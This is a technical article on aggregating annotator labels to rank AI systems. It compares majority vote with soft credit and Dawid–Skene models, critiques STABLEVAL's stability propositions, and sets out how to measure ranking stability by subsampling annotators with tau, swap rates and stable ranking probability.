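*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes this as the simplest correction for the bias from counting a classifier's labels. If the evaluator uses the same t and f for every system, the correction restores the size of the gaps but can't change the order. It turns 56 and 53 back into 60 and 55, and it magnifies the random errors by the same factor as the gap. If one-sided mistakes have reversed the order, the evaluator has to estimate t and f separately for each system to correct it. In the example with ten mistakes, t is 50/60 for C, and dividing C's score of 0.50 by this gives 0.60 again.

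A single wrong label in a shared answer key can hurt some systems more than others, and whether it affects their ranking depends partly on the performance measure. In Ferrante and colleagues' example, a search system that placed a mislabelled document first could lose a lead of up to 0.089 in average precision over one that placed it fifth. If the evaluator instead scored each system by the share of relevant documents among its top five results, both would lose 0.2 and their order would stay the same.

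### Votes decided by one annotator

Even when t and f are the same for every system, labeling mistakes can make a ranking unstable, because the labels may depend heavily on who took part. Majority vote is sensitive to this when a vote is close, because it counts a narrow split as a whole point.

Suppose three of five annotators accept an output and two reject it, and an evaluator draws three of the five at random. Three of the ten possible panels contain both annotators who rejected the output, and in those panels the majority label changes to "reject". Credit based on the majority label is 1 in seven panels and 0 in three, which gives a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The vote share is 1/3 in three panels, 2/3 in six and 1 in one, which gives a variance of only 0.04.

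Rounding makes the credit more stable when the vote is more lopsided. If four annotators accept the output and one rejects it, every panel of three has a majority for accepting it, so the majority credit never changes. The vote share is sometimes 2/3 and sometimes 1, with a variance of 0.027. Across a whole study, majority vote would give steadier credits if four-to-one votes outnumbered three-to-two votes by more than about 6.4 to one. Five independent and equally good annotators would each have to be right about 93% of the time for that to happen.

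Steadier credits also do not translate fully into steadier rankings, because soft credit narrows the gaps between systems. Suppose the five annotators are each right 70% of the time. Drawing three of them then produces the following results:

| | Majority vote | Vote share |
|---|---|---|
| Typical variation in an item's credit (standard deviation) | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Expected gap between two systems, as a share of the true gap | 0.57 | 0.40 |
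| Variation divided by gap | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The vote share varies 45% less than the majority credit, but relative to the gap it has to preserve, the reduction is only 22%.

Posterior expected credit can behave like either method, depending on how accurate the annotators are assumed to be. For the three-to-two vote, if half of all outputs are correct and every annotator is assumed to be right 70% of the time, the variance of the credit is 0.044, about the same as for the vote share. If the assumed accuracy is 90%, the variance rises to 0.14, because a single vote can then move the credit most of the way from 0 to 1. Assuming high accuracy therefore removes much of the benefit of not rounding.

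Both the number of close votes and whether the labels flip together affect how stable a ranking will be. In the earlier example of systems C and D, suppose that the ten correct outputs of C that received the wrong label each lost by three votes to two, and that all the other votes were unanimous.

If the same three annotators rejected all ten outputs, any change of panel that flips one of the ten labels flips them all. D ranks first by 55 to 50 with seven of the ten possible panels of three, and C ranks first by 60 to 55 with the other three.

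If each of the ten possible trios among the five people instead rejected a different one of the ten outputs, every panel would reverse exactly three of the labels. C would then score 53 in all ten panels, and D would wrongly stay first every time. This ranking is more stable than in the earlier case, where D keeps first place in 70% of the panels, even though the labels, their accuracy and the number of close votes are the same.

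### Relying on one good annotator

The most accurate way to combine labels is often to give some annotators much more weight than others. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state the best rule for choosing between two labels. If annotators make their mistakes independently and both labels are equally likely beforehand, an annotator who is right with probability p should have a weight proportional to

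ln(p / (1 − p)).

This is also how Dawid–Skene weighs the votes when an annotator's accuracy is the same for both labels.

If one annotator's weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others, the best rule is to copy her labels and ignore everyone else's. Berend and Sapir (2001) explain in *Optimality of the Expert Rule Under Partial Information* that this happens when her odds of being right are greater than the product of the others' odds. The three annotators in the previous section are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, so the first annotator's odds are 9 and the product of the others' is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Such cases are common only in small panels. If annotators' accuracies are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, Berend and Sapir's formula shows that the probability of such a case is about 20% for a panel of five and less than 5% for a panel of seven.

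Suppose the evaluator copies the labels of the best of these three annotators, and she then leaves. The evaluator, who knows how accurate the remaining two are, uses their shared label when they agree and tosses a coin when they don't. The new labels are right 60% of the time and differ from hers on 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of the items. Under majority vote, her departure can change a label only if the remaining two disagree, which happens on 48% of the items. The coin toss then picks the label she didn't choose half of the time, so 24% of the majority labels change.

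If one of the weaker annotators leaves instead, the more accurate rule's labels stay the same. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that the best rule for two annotators of different accuracy is to follow the better one, so the evaluator still copies the best annotator. Majority vote now needs a tie-break when the remaining two disagree, which changes 21% of its labels.

C and D have 60 and 55 correct outputs out of 100. The last three rows of the table give the approximate probability that their order stays the same, ignoring ties.

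| | Copying the best annotator | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy with all three | 90% | 79% |
| Labels that change if the best annotator leaves | 42% | 24% |
| Labels that change if a weaker annotator leaves | 0% | 21% |
| Labels that change, average of the three departures | 14% | 22% |
| Same order if the best annotator leaves | 54% | 67% |
| Same order if a weaker annotator leaves | 100% | 67% |
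| Same order, average of the three departures | 85% | 67% |

Which method is more stable depends on how stability is measured. Bonagiri and colleagues' definition averages over random subsets of annotators, and by that measure the more accurate rule is more stable here. But an evaluator may want to know whether the ranking would stay the same if any one annotator were removed, for example because critics object to her. Majority vote does better by that standard, although its ranking stays the same only two times in three.

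The weakness disappears if there is a second good annotator, and the more accurate rule is then also the more stable one, whoever leaves. Shapley and Grofman give an example with five people, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. The best rule follows the two good annotators when they agree and lets the other three decide when they don't. It is right 92.7% of the time, compared with 87.7% for majority vote. If one of the good annotators leaves, 9% of the best rule's labels change, compared with 15% under majority vote. If one of the other three leaves, the figures are 4% and 11%.

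These calculations assume that the evaluator knows how accurate the annotators are. In practice the evaluator must estimate their accuracies, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) points out that the result about the best rule does not cover estimates. Small errors in them can change the rule completely. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three annotators are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, and the best rule is to use the third annotator's label. If the first annotator's accuracy rises to 65%, the best rule is a simple majority vote.

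The switch happens at 60.9%. At that point, both rules are right 70% of the time, but they give different labels to 22% of the items. An evaluator who checked 50 of the first annotator's labels against trusted ones would estimate that annotator's accuracy with a standard error of about seven percentage points, so repeated estimates could fall on either side of the threshold. The labels would then change substantially from one estimate to the next, while their accuracy stayed the same. Posterior expected credit avoids this switch because its credits change gradually with the estimated accuracies.

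### The best scores and the best order

Even the best estimates of the systems' scores may not rank the systems in the best order. Statisticians who compare hospitals or schools have studied this problem for decades. Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, consider how to estimate individual values, estimate their distribution, and rank them. The posterior mean, the average of a value over its posterior distribution, minimises the expected squared error of the individual values. But posterior means can give poor estimates of the distribution and poor rankings, and no set of estimates is best for all three goals.

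Suppose we know that one system's true score is 0.60. A rival's true score depends on whether a group of strict annotators is right. It has a 70% chance of being 0.62 and a 30% chance of being 0.50, so its posterior mean is 0.584. Ranking by posterior mean puts the rival second, although it has a 70% chance of being the better system. A buyer who loses money for every point of quality a system lacks should choose the first system, because its expected score is higher, but someone who only wants the order to be right should put the rival first.

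Lin, Louis and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models*, trace the difference to the definition of a rank. A system's rank depends on how many others it beats, regardless of the margin. To minimise the expected squared error of the ranks, one adds up each system's probabilities of beating the others and sorts the systems by the total. Other goals need different rules. For example, to identify the top tenth of the systems, one should sort them by their probability of being in that group.

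The rules agree if the posterior distributions are stochastically ordered. This means that for any two systems, the same one is at least as likely as the other to exceed a threshold, whatever the threshold is. In the example, the rival is more likely to exceed 0.61 but less likely to exceed 0.55, so the condition fails.

It can also fail when some scores are more certain than others. Henderson and Hartman (2025), in *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking*, give a formula for a system's expected percentile in a large pool. Let d be the system's observed score minus the pool average, σ its standard error and τ the standard deviation of the true scores. If the true scores and the errors follow normal distributions, the expected percentile is

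Φ(d √(B / (2σ² + τ²))), with B = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The posterior mean is the pool average plus B × d. The following table applies both formulas to a pool with an average of 0.50 and a τ of 0.10. The standard errors are roughly what 25 and 250 items would give.

| | 25 items | 250 items |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 0.700 | 0.605 |
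| Standard error | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| Posterior mean | 0.600 | 0.595 |
| Expected percentile | 79 | 82 |

Ranking by posterior mean puts the system with 25 items first, but ranking by expected percentile puts it second because its true score is less certain and a system near the top of the pool can fall more places than it can rise. Ranking by observed scores would favour it even more. Lin and colleagues note that ranking by such unadjusted estimates tends to push the units with the largest variances to the extremes.

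An evaluator comparing AI systems can largely avoid this conflict by collecting the same number of items for each system and the same number of labels for each item. The standard errors will then be similar, and under Henderson and Hartman's model, both rules give the same order when the standard errors are equal.

Posterior means also lie closer together than the true values, just as soft credit understates the gaps between systems. Lockwood's *triple_goal* function for the statistical language R provides two alternatives to posterior means that counteract this, along with the expected ranks. An evaluator could therefore publish one set of numbers for the scores and another for the ranking. Lin and colleagues warn that even the best possible ranks can be poor when the data are weak, and recommend always reporting how well the ranks are likely to perform.

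All these rules are designed to estimate the true values or the true ranks, and none minimises the changes when annotators leave. Posterior expected credit is itself a posterior mean, so its stability needs a separate argument.

### STABLEVAL's two propositions

Bonagiri and colleagues make that argument in two propositions. In Proposition 1, which concerns majority vote, they state that if a single vote decided the label of at least one item, the expected tau-b between the full ranking and the ranking from a random subset of annotators is below 1. In their proof sketch, they argue that dropping annotators can flip the item's label, which changes a system's score and can change the ranking when the gaps between scores are small enough.

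The proposition itself omits the condition about the gaps and is false without it. Suppose two systems have 90 and 10 correct outputs out of 100, and the annotators vote unanimously on every output except one, where they split three to two. Every panel of three annotators ranks the systems in the same order, so the expected tau-b is exactly 1.

With the condition added, the proposition is true, but it doesn't show that majority vote is worse than soft credit. Any method's ranking can change if dropping annotators moves the scores by more than the gap between them. In the example of eight answers and five annotators, the vote share puts system A first in six of the ten panels of three, while majority vote does so in five. The vote share is slightly more stable, but it still puts B first in three panels, so its expected tau-b would also be below 1.

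In Proposition 2, Bonagiri and colleagues analyze STABLEVAL with a fixed pool of annotators as the number of items grows without limit. They assume that the model is correct, that the labels determine its parameters, and that the estimates converge to the true values. They conclude that the scores from any subset of annotators converge to the scores from the full set. If the final scores are distinct, the rankings also become identical.

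The estimated error rates converge under these assumptions, but the scores don't necessarily converge. STABLEVAL's shared class prior pulls credits towards the pool average. The strength of this pull depends on how informative the annotators' votes are, and therefore on the number of annotators.

Suppose half of the outputs in the pool are correct, every annotator is right 80% of the time, and the model uses both rates. If one annotator labels each output, the output's credit is 0.8 or 0.2. A system with a true score of 0.7 receives the label "correct" on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of its outputs, so its score tends to 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.57. With three annotators it tends to 0.63, and with five to 0.66. Adding more items makes each score more precise but does not remove the differences between them.

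The systems still rank in their true order in this example. The expected score is 0.5 + λ(θ − 0.5), where λ is 0.36 for one annotator, 0.66 for three and 0.81 for five. Since λ is the same for every system, it changes the size of the gaps but not their direction. With two possible labels, the proposition's conclusion about rankings therefore holds, although its conclusion about scores does not. But majority vote also preserves the order if the annotators are better than chance and make mistakes at the same rates for every system. The formula f + (t − f)θ then applies to every subset, and with enough items every subset gives the true order. So the proposition gives no theoretical reason to prefer STABLEVAL to majority vote for stability.

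With three possible labels, even the conclusion about rankings can fail. Suppose all of system E's answers are partly correct and earn half a point each, so its true score is 0.50. System F has 60% correct and 40% incorrect answers, for a true score of 0.60. Both systems have the same number of answers. One of four annotators, a specialist, is always right. The other three are lenient: they recognise correct and incorrect answers, but independently call 90% of partly correct answers correct. If the number of answers is unlimited and the model has learned every error rate exactly, the scores are as follows:

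| Annotators | E, posterior expected credit | F, posterior expected credit | E, majority vote | F, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| The specialist and two others | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| The three lenient annotators | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

With all four annotators, the posterior identifies every label correctly and correctly ranks F first. Without the specialist, an answer that all three lenient annotators accepted could be either correct or partly correct. The posterior averages over the two possibilities, which raises E's score and lowers F's enough to put E first. One of the four possible panels of three therefore reverses the ranking, so the average tau-b is 0.5. Majority vote labels only 57% of the answers correctly and wrongly ranks E first, but it does so in every panel, so its average tau-b is 1.

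The remedy is to include the systems in the model. Researchers in psychology and sociology face the same problem when they use questionnaires to sort people into hidden classes and then compare groups. *Relating latent class membership to external variables* (Bakk and Kuha, 2020) explains that fitting the model without the groups and comparing the assigned classes afterwards gives biased results. Drawing each person's class at random from the posterior, instead of choosing the most probable class, works no better, because the posterior still ignores the groups. According to *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis*, Bolck and colleagues proved that the usual procedure always understates the association between group and class, as measured by log-odds ratios.

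When the groups are AI systems, the evaluator can give each system its own class prior. At the maximum-likelihood solution, a system's average posterior probabilities equal its estimated prior, which converges to the true proportions of its labels. The scores from different subsets of annotators then converge, as Proposition 2 requires, if each subset is large enough to identify the model. In the example, the three lenient annotators would eventually give E a score of 0.50 and F a score of 0.60.

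Bakk and Kuha also describe a two-step version that suits this purpose. The evaluator first estimates the annotators' confusion matrices from all the systems' outputs together, then keeps those matrices fixed while estimating the proportion of each label for each system. This uses all the data on the annotators, but it still assumes that they judge every system with the same error rates. If they are stricter with one system than with another, the estimates will show the difference in strictness as a difference in quality.

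## Measuring ranking stability by subsampling annotators

Few evaluators can afford to repeat a study with new annotators, so they usually measure ranking stability by subsampling the annotators they already have. As a formula, the definition of stability that Bonagiri and colleagues use is

Stability = E[τ_b(rank(S_R), rank(S_R′))].

R is the full panel of annotators, R′ is a subset of m annotators drawn at random without replacement, and rank(S_R) is the ranking the method produces from R's labels. E is the average over all subsets of size m. The definition does not specify m, and Bonagiri and colleagues do not report which value they used.

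In practice, the measurement has eight steps:

1. Fix the items and the systems.
2. Decide to draw whole annotators, keeping or dropping all of a person's labels together.
3. Choose the subset size m and draw m annotators at random.
4. Refit the aggregation method from scratch on the remaining labels.
5. Score and rank the systems.
6. Compare the ranking with the full panel's, or with the ranking from a second subset that shares no annotators with the first.
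7. Repeat with many subsets, using the same ones for every aggregation method.
8. Report the result with its uncertainty, the subset size and the number of subsets.

Keeping the items fixed matters because a ranking can stay stable when the items vary and still depend on who did the labelling. Many published stability checks vary the items instead. *Rank-Deviation Quality* (2026) tests whether 12 search systems keep their order when fewer queries are available, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) does the same for automatic metrics with fewer test inputs.

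### Drawing people instead of labels

An annotator's habits affect all of her labels. If she consistently prefers one system's style, the ranking may depend on whether she took part. Drawing a few random labels for each item hides this dependence because every draw then includes some of her labels, whereas sampling annotators includes either all of her labels or none.

In the earlier example of eight answers and five annotators, suppose systems A and B each had 100 answers instead of four, with the same voting patterns repeated 25 times. The average vote share favours A by 0.05. If the evaluator draws three whole annotators, this gap has a standard deviation of 0.15, and A ranks first in six of the ten possible panels. If the evaluator instead draws three of the five labels separately for each answer, the standard deviation is only 0.02 and A ranks first in about 99% of draws, which hides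 how heavily the ranking depends on the panel.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, 2026) found the same problem in significance tests. They used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, to simulate comparisons between a model that matched the human raters and one with 30% of its responses altered. With 5,000 labels, the p-value for the difference in accuracy (the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the models were equally good) was 0.045 when they resampled whole raters and 0.019 when they resampled raters separately for each conversation. The second method ignores who gave each label, so it made the evidence look stronger than it was.

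The gap was wider for a collection of social media comments that raters had labelled in batches of 20. Pandita and colleagues needed 500 labels to find a significant difference in accuracy when they resampled separately for each comment, and 2,500 when they kept the batches together.

### Choosing the size of the subsets

A subset of nine annotators out of ten will nearly always give a ranking close to the full panel's, but a subset of two often will not. A stability figure is therefore hard to interpret without the subset size.

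For a simple case, the effect of the size has an exact formula. Suppose every annotator labels every item and each system's score is its average vote share. Each annotator's labels then give one estimate of the gap between two systems, and the panel's estimate is the mean of these. If s is the standard deviation of the annotators' individual gaps and N is the number of annotators, the gap from a random subset of m annotators differs from the full panel's gap by a typical amount (standard deviation) of

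s √(1/m − 1/N).

The table compares several ways of varying the panel, holding the items fixed.

| Comparison | Typical difference in the gap | With 20 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Full panel and the panel without one annotator | s / √(N(N − 1)) | 0.05s |
| Full panel and a random half of it | s / √N | 0.22s |
| Full panel and the whole population it came from | s / √N | 0.22s |
| Two independent panels of N annotators | s √(2/N) | 0.32s |
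| Two halves with no annotators in common | 2s / √N | 0.45s |

Keeping a random half of the panel is a sensible default, because the half differs from the full panel about as much as the full panel differs from the population of possible annotators. Keeping a random third imitates a repeat of the study with an entirely new panel of the same size.

Removing one annotator at a time tests whether the result depends on a single person. In a large panel, the ranking will almost always look stable under this test. With 65 annotators, the typical change from removing one is only an eighth of the panel's own sampling uncertainty, so a different 65 people could easily produce a different ranking even if removing any one annotator leaves this one unchanged.

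These sizes are only a rough guide for majority vote or Dawid–Skene, because their scores are not simple averages over annotators. Majority vote also needs a rule for ties when m is even. If ties are broken at random, some of the measured instability comes from the tie-breaking, so odd sizes are better when every annotator labels every item. Dawid–Skene needs at least three annotators, so a panel of five allows only subsamples of three or four.

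Some evaluators bootstrap the annotators instead, drawing N of them with replacement so that some appear more than once and others not at all. For averages, this produces about as much variation as drawing half of the panel without replacement. Bootstrapping is risky with Dawid–Skene, which treats two copies of one person as two independent people who always agree. Such a pair can dominate the estimates, as in the earlier example of two annotators with identical labels. Drawing subsets without replacement avoids creating these copies.

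An evaluator can also repeat the measurement at several subsample sizes and plot the results. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of speech synthesis in Indian languages, compares rankings from growing numbers of raters with the ranking from all of them. The Spearman correlation reached 0.95 with 100 to 200 raters, depending on the number of systems compared, and seven systems required about 100. The scores were still uncertain at that point, so the ranking stabilized before the differences between scores did.

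Part of the rise in such a curve is automatic, because the correlation is 1 by definition when the subset includes every annotator, however unreliable they are. The number of annotators needed to reach 0.95 therefore depends partly on how many took part in the full study.

### Overlap between the rankings

Comparing a subset with the full panel overstates how well the ranking would hold up with new people, because the two rankings share labels. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*. They had two new assessors relabel documents for each of the 43 topics in a well-known search benchmark, then compared the resulting rankings of search systems with the official one. Mean tau was 0.897 when they chose at random between the original assessor and the two new ones for each topic, and 0.879 when they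 used only the new assessors.

Overlap can also distort a comparison between study designs. Riley and colleagues had three ratings for each translation and simulated studies by choosing among them, to test whether a fixed number of ratings is better divided as one for each of n documents or two for each of n/2. If every simulated study used the same documents, two studies of the first design would share n/3 ratings on average, and two of the second would share 2n/3. The second design would then look more repeatable simply because its studies shared more data. Riley and colleagues corrected this by drawing new documents for each study, which made the expected overlap equal.

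Splitting the annotators into two disjoint halves removes the overlap, but each ranking then comes from only half as many people. By the formulas above, the two halves differ by √2 times as much as two independent full-sized panels would. A split-half comparison therefore underestimates how well the full panel's ranking would repeat, while comparing a half with the full panel overestimates it. Both are easy to report, and *BenchBrowser* (2026) does so for subsets of benchmark questions, measuring tau between a subset and the full set and between two independently drawn subsets of equal size.

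*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (May 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with a panel of five for each category of 50. They judged five aspects, such as composition and brush technique, by rating each painting from 1 to 5 and by choosing between pairs. The table gives average Spearman correlations between the rankings of the paintings.

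| Comparison | Pairwise choices | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Four experts and all five | 0.975 | 0.953 |
| Three experts and all five | 0.947 | 0.910 |
| One expert and all five | 0.860 | 0.791 |
| Two halves of the panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |

The same ratings could be given a stability of 0.95 or 0.76, depending on the comparison. The two halves of the panel, one with two experts and the other with three, agree with each other slightly less than a single expert agrees with the full panel. This fits the formula for averages, by which a single expert's gap would typically differ from the full panel's by 0.89s and the two halves' gaps would differ from each other by 0.91s.

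Pairwise choices were more stable in every row, but they took about 108 hours in total, compared with about seven for the ratings. For each aspect, an expert compared 612 pairs but rated only 50 paintings. The table therefore does not show which format gives the more stable ranking for the same effort. It also does not support the study's suggestion that one expert making pairwise choices is comparable to three experts giving ratings, since the result for one expert making pairwise choices, 0.860, is about midway between the results for one and three raters.

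If the whole annotator pool shares a bias, both halves will have it, even when no annotator is in both. In the search evaluation results reported in NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings*, rankings based on single judges' labels agreed slightly more with one another (mean tau of 0.963) than with the more trusted ranking based on adjudicated labels (mean tau of 0.956).

### Refitting the method and handling lost labels

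The evaluator should rerun the whole aggregation for each subset, including the majority vote that starts EM, and re-estimate the annotators' confusion matrices and the class prior. Reusing the full panel's confusion matrices would make the ranking look more stable than it is, because the excluded annotators' votes helped estimate everyone else's error rates and would still influence the result.

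Some methods also give slightly different results when run twice on the same data. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the pairwise scores depend on the order in which the program processes the comparisons, so even the full panel's rankings had a correlation of 0.991 with the reference instead of 1. An evaluator should check for this before drawing subsets, because a subset's correlation of 0.975 is closer to the maximum when the maximum is 0.991 than when it is 1.

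Dropping annotators can leave some items with no labels. In the QAGS data on summaries, 169 annotators supplied an average of three labels per sentence. Dropping half of them would leave about one sentence in eight, or roughly 119 of 953, without labels. On MT-Bench, if seven different people had labelled each response, dropping half of the 65 annotators would leave fewer than 1% of responses without labels, but dropping four-fifths would leave 19% without any.

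Aggregation methods differ in how they treat items left with no labels. A majority-vote program may skip the item, pick a label at random or score it as zero. Posterior expected credit falls back on the class prior and gives the item the average credit for the whole pool. If each method follows its own default, the comparison between methods will partly measure those defaults.

A fairer rule is to remove the item for every method. The evaluator should also remove the other systems' answers to the same question, so that all systems are compared on the same questions. The full panel's ranking should then be recomputed on the remaining items. Otherwise, a change in the ranking could come from the missing items instead of the missing annotators.

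If many items lose all their labels, the subsets are too small. When fixed groups of people labelled separate batches, the evaluator can draw some annotators from each group so that every item keeps a label. Pandita and colleagues draw raters within batches this way, but they also resample the batches and the items. No sampling rule helps when there are only two annotators, as in the medical summaries that Bonagiri and colleagues tested, because every smaller subset is one person, and no model can estimate a person's error rates from that person's labels alone.

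### Comparing the statistics

Mean tau doesn't show which systems move. Suppose an evaluator ranks six systems with ten subsets of annotators. Seven subsets reproduce the full panel's ranking, and in each of the other three, one pair of neighbours swaps places. Each swap lowers tau to 0.867, so the mean is

(7 × 1 + 3 × 0.867) / 10 = 0.96.

The same mean could arise if the top two systems swapped three times, or if three separate pairs swapped once each.

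| Statistic | First and second swap in three subsets | First and second, third and fourth, fifth and sixth swap once each |
|---|---|---|
| Mean tau | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Average standard deviation of a system's rank | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Average range of a system's rank | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Highest swap rate for any pair | 30% | 10% |
| Subsets with the same winner | 70% | 90% |
| Average overlap of the top three | 100% | 97% |

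A buyer who wants the best system should worry more about the first case, but someone who publishes the whole list may prefer that case because four of the six positions never change.

Bonagiri and colleagues define stability by tau-b, but for the real datasets they report the standard deviation and range of ranks, for which lower values mean greater stability. The evaluator calculates the standard deviation of each system's ranks across subsets, then averages over the systems. The range is the difference between a system's best and worst rank. It depends only on the extreme subsets and cannot shrink as the evaluator draws more subsets, so ranges are comparable only when the number of subsets is the same.

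The swap rate, which goes back to Ellen Voorhees's work on search evaluation, describes each pair of systems separately, so it can reveal unstable pairs that a high average tau would hide. Parry and colleagues count how often each member of the pair ranks higher across the samples and divide the smaller count by the number of samples. The rate ranges from 0 to 0.5, where 0.5 means the order is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Across 10,000 samples of assessors, they found that some pairs swapped often despite large differences in score, particularly pairs in which one search system used a large language model and the other a smaller neural model.

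Jung and Lease average over all the pairs instead, which gives the chance that two rankings put a random pair in opposite orders. Without ties, this chance determines tau, but with ties it may not. They treat two classifiers as tied if the difference between them is not statistically significant. When they used crowdworkers' labels to rank ten classifiers by precision (the share of documents marked relevant that really are relevant), only one of the 45 pairs was in the wrong order. Without ties, that would give a tau of 0.956, but they reported 0.86. An evaluator who allows ties should therefore report how many pairs reversed and how many became tied.

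Top-k overlap is the share of the top k systems that stay in the top k after subsampling. It suits shortlist decisions and can reveal differences that a correlation understates. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the correlations after removing one expert were almost equal for pairwise choices and ratings. On average, though, 8.6 of the top ten paintings stayed in the top ten under pairwise choices, compared with 7.1 under ratings.

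### Stable ranking probability

When some systems are much better than others, their order stays the same across repeats, and these easy pairs raise mean tau towards 1 whatever the evaluator does. Suppose 15 systems form 105 pairs, of which 90 never change order. If each of the 15 close pairs reverses in 10% of repeats, mean tau is 0.97, and if each reverses in 20%, it is still 0.94. But if the reversals are independent, the chance that all 15 close pairs keep their order falls from 21% to 4%.

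Riley and colleagues designed stable ranking probability (SRP) to focus on the difficult pairs. Let E be a set of studies that use the same method, and let P contain every ordered pair of different studies in E. Then

SRP(E) = (1/|P|) Σ SR(e₁, e₂),

where the sum runs over all the pairs (e₁, e₂) in P. SR(e₁, e₂) is 1 if every system that is significantly better than another in e₁ also scores higher than it in e₂, and 0 otherwise. The differences in e₂ need not be significant. SRP is therefore the probability that a repeat of the study would preserve the direction of every significant difference in the original.

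If the first study finds ten significant differences and the second reverses even one of them, the pair counts as a failure. Riley and colleagues also tried requiring significance in both studies, but the result was nearly always close to 0. They tested about a dozen stability measures in all, including average tau, and all led to the same recommendations. They preferred SRP because its results covered a wider range and are easy to interpret as probabilities.

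A permutation test determines which differences are significant. For each pair of systems, the test makes 500 random shuffles of which system produced which translation, keeping the segments of each document together. It then checks how often the shuffled scores differ by as much as the real ones. A difference is significant if the p-value is 0.05 or lower.

To apply this to annotator subsampling, the evaluator treats each subset as one study, tests every pair of systems within it, and checks the results against the rankings from the other subsets. As with tau, overlap between subsets will make agreement look higher than it would be with new annotators.

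At the other extreme, a study that finds no significant differences automatically has an SR of 1, because no later study can contradict it. A set of studies too small to detect anything would have a perfect SRP of 1. Reports of SRP therefore need to include the average number of significant pairs, and comparisons between methods are safest when the methods have similar averages.

### How many subsets to draw

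Ten subsets are rarely enough to compare aggregation methods. In the example of six systems, the ten values of tau have a standard deviation of 0.064, so their mean of 0.96 has a standard error of 0.064/√10, or about 0.02. If a second method had the same spread on ten other subsets, the difference between the two means would have a standard error of about 0.03. A difference of 0.003 would therefore be too small to detect. Each method would need roughly 3,300 subsets for that difference to be twice its standard error.

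Using the same subsets for both methods greatly reduces this number, because much of the variation comes from the annotators and affects both methods alike. In the example of eight answers, majority vote and vote share give the same result for nine of the ten panels of three. The exception is the panel of annotators 3, 4 and 5, where majority vote produces a tie and vote share puts A first. The evaluator should calculate the difference between the methods for each subset, then report the mean difference and its standard error. If two methods differ on 5% of the subsets, each time by a swap of two neighbouring systems, about 390 shared subsets are enough to detect a mean difference of 0.003.

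Bonagiri and colleagues report using ten repetitions for each configuration in their stability analysis. *Rank-Deviation Quality* uses 300 draws for each subset size, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* uses 1,000. Computing time is seldom a reason to stop at ten. Bonagiri and colleagues ran all their simulations in about five hours on one computer and describe the computation for their other experiments as negligible.

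Jung and Lease compare methods with a test by the statistician Harold Hotelling. If x is a trusted ranking and y and z are the rankings from two methods, it tests whether the correlations r_xy and r_xz differ, allowing for the correlation between y and z:

t = (r_xy − r_xz) √((n − 3)(1 + r_yz)) / √(2(1 − r_xy² − r_xz² − r_yz² + 2 r_xy r_xz r_yz)).

Here n is the number of items ranked. In their example, n is 120 and the correlations are 0.73, 0.61 and 0.66, which gives a t of 2.38 and a p-value of 0.02. With six systems, the same correlations would give a t of 0.38, far below the 3.18 needed for significance at the 5% level. The sample in this test is the set of systems, so drawing more subsets of annotators does not increase n.

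Drawing more subsets also cannot make up for a small panel. Five annotators form only ten subsets of three, and an evaluator can check all of them, which removes the error from random drawing. In the example of eight answers, A ranks first in five of the ten subsets under majority vote. A would rank first in all four remaining subsets if annotator 5 had never taken part, but in only one of four if annotator 1 had been missing instead. Recomputing the stability figure with each annotator left out in turn shows how much it depends on who was in the original panel.

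### Too few systems

With two systems, tau can only show whether their order held. Two of the datasets that Bonagiri and colleagues tested, QAGS and ConvAbuse, have only two systems. ConvAbuse contains conversations with two chatbots that annotators rated for abuse. All three aggregation methods kept the same order in every subset, so the gap between the systems was large compared with the differences between the annotators, but this result can't show which method is more stable. With no reversals in ten subsets, the true reversal rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

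For two systems it is more informative to report the gap and how much it varies with the panel. If σ is the standard deviation of the change in the gap from one panel to another and the changes are roughly normal, a gap of g will reverse with probability

Φ(−g/σ),

where Φ is the same function as in Henderson and Hartman's formula. In the example of A and B, the gap under vote share is 0.05 and s is 0.41. For two independent panels of five annotators, σ is therefore 0.41 × √(2/5), or 0.26. Another five people would put B first about 42% of the time, although an estimate based on five annotators is very rough.

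Adding a few more systems does not solve the problem if they are far apart. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The two groups still ranked the six models identically (tau = 1).

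Jha then calculated how easily the rankings could have differed. Replacing one group with the other typically changed the gap between two models by 2.6 percentage points, so any two models less than 4.3 points apart had at least a 5% chance of swapping places. The closest two, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance. For models spread evenly over the same range of scores, the probability that at least one would change places was 28% with six models, 86% with ten and almost 100% with twenty.

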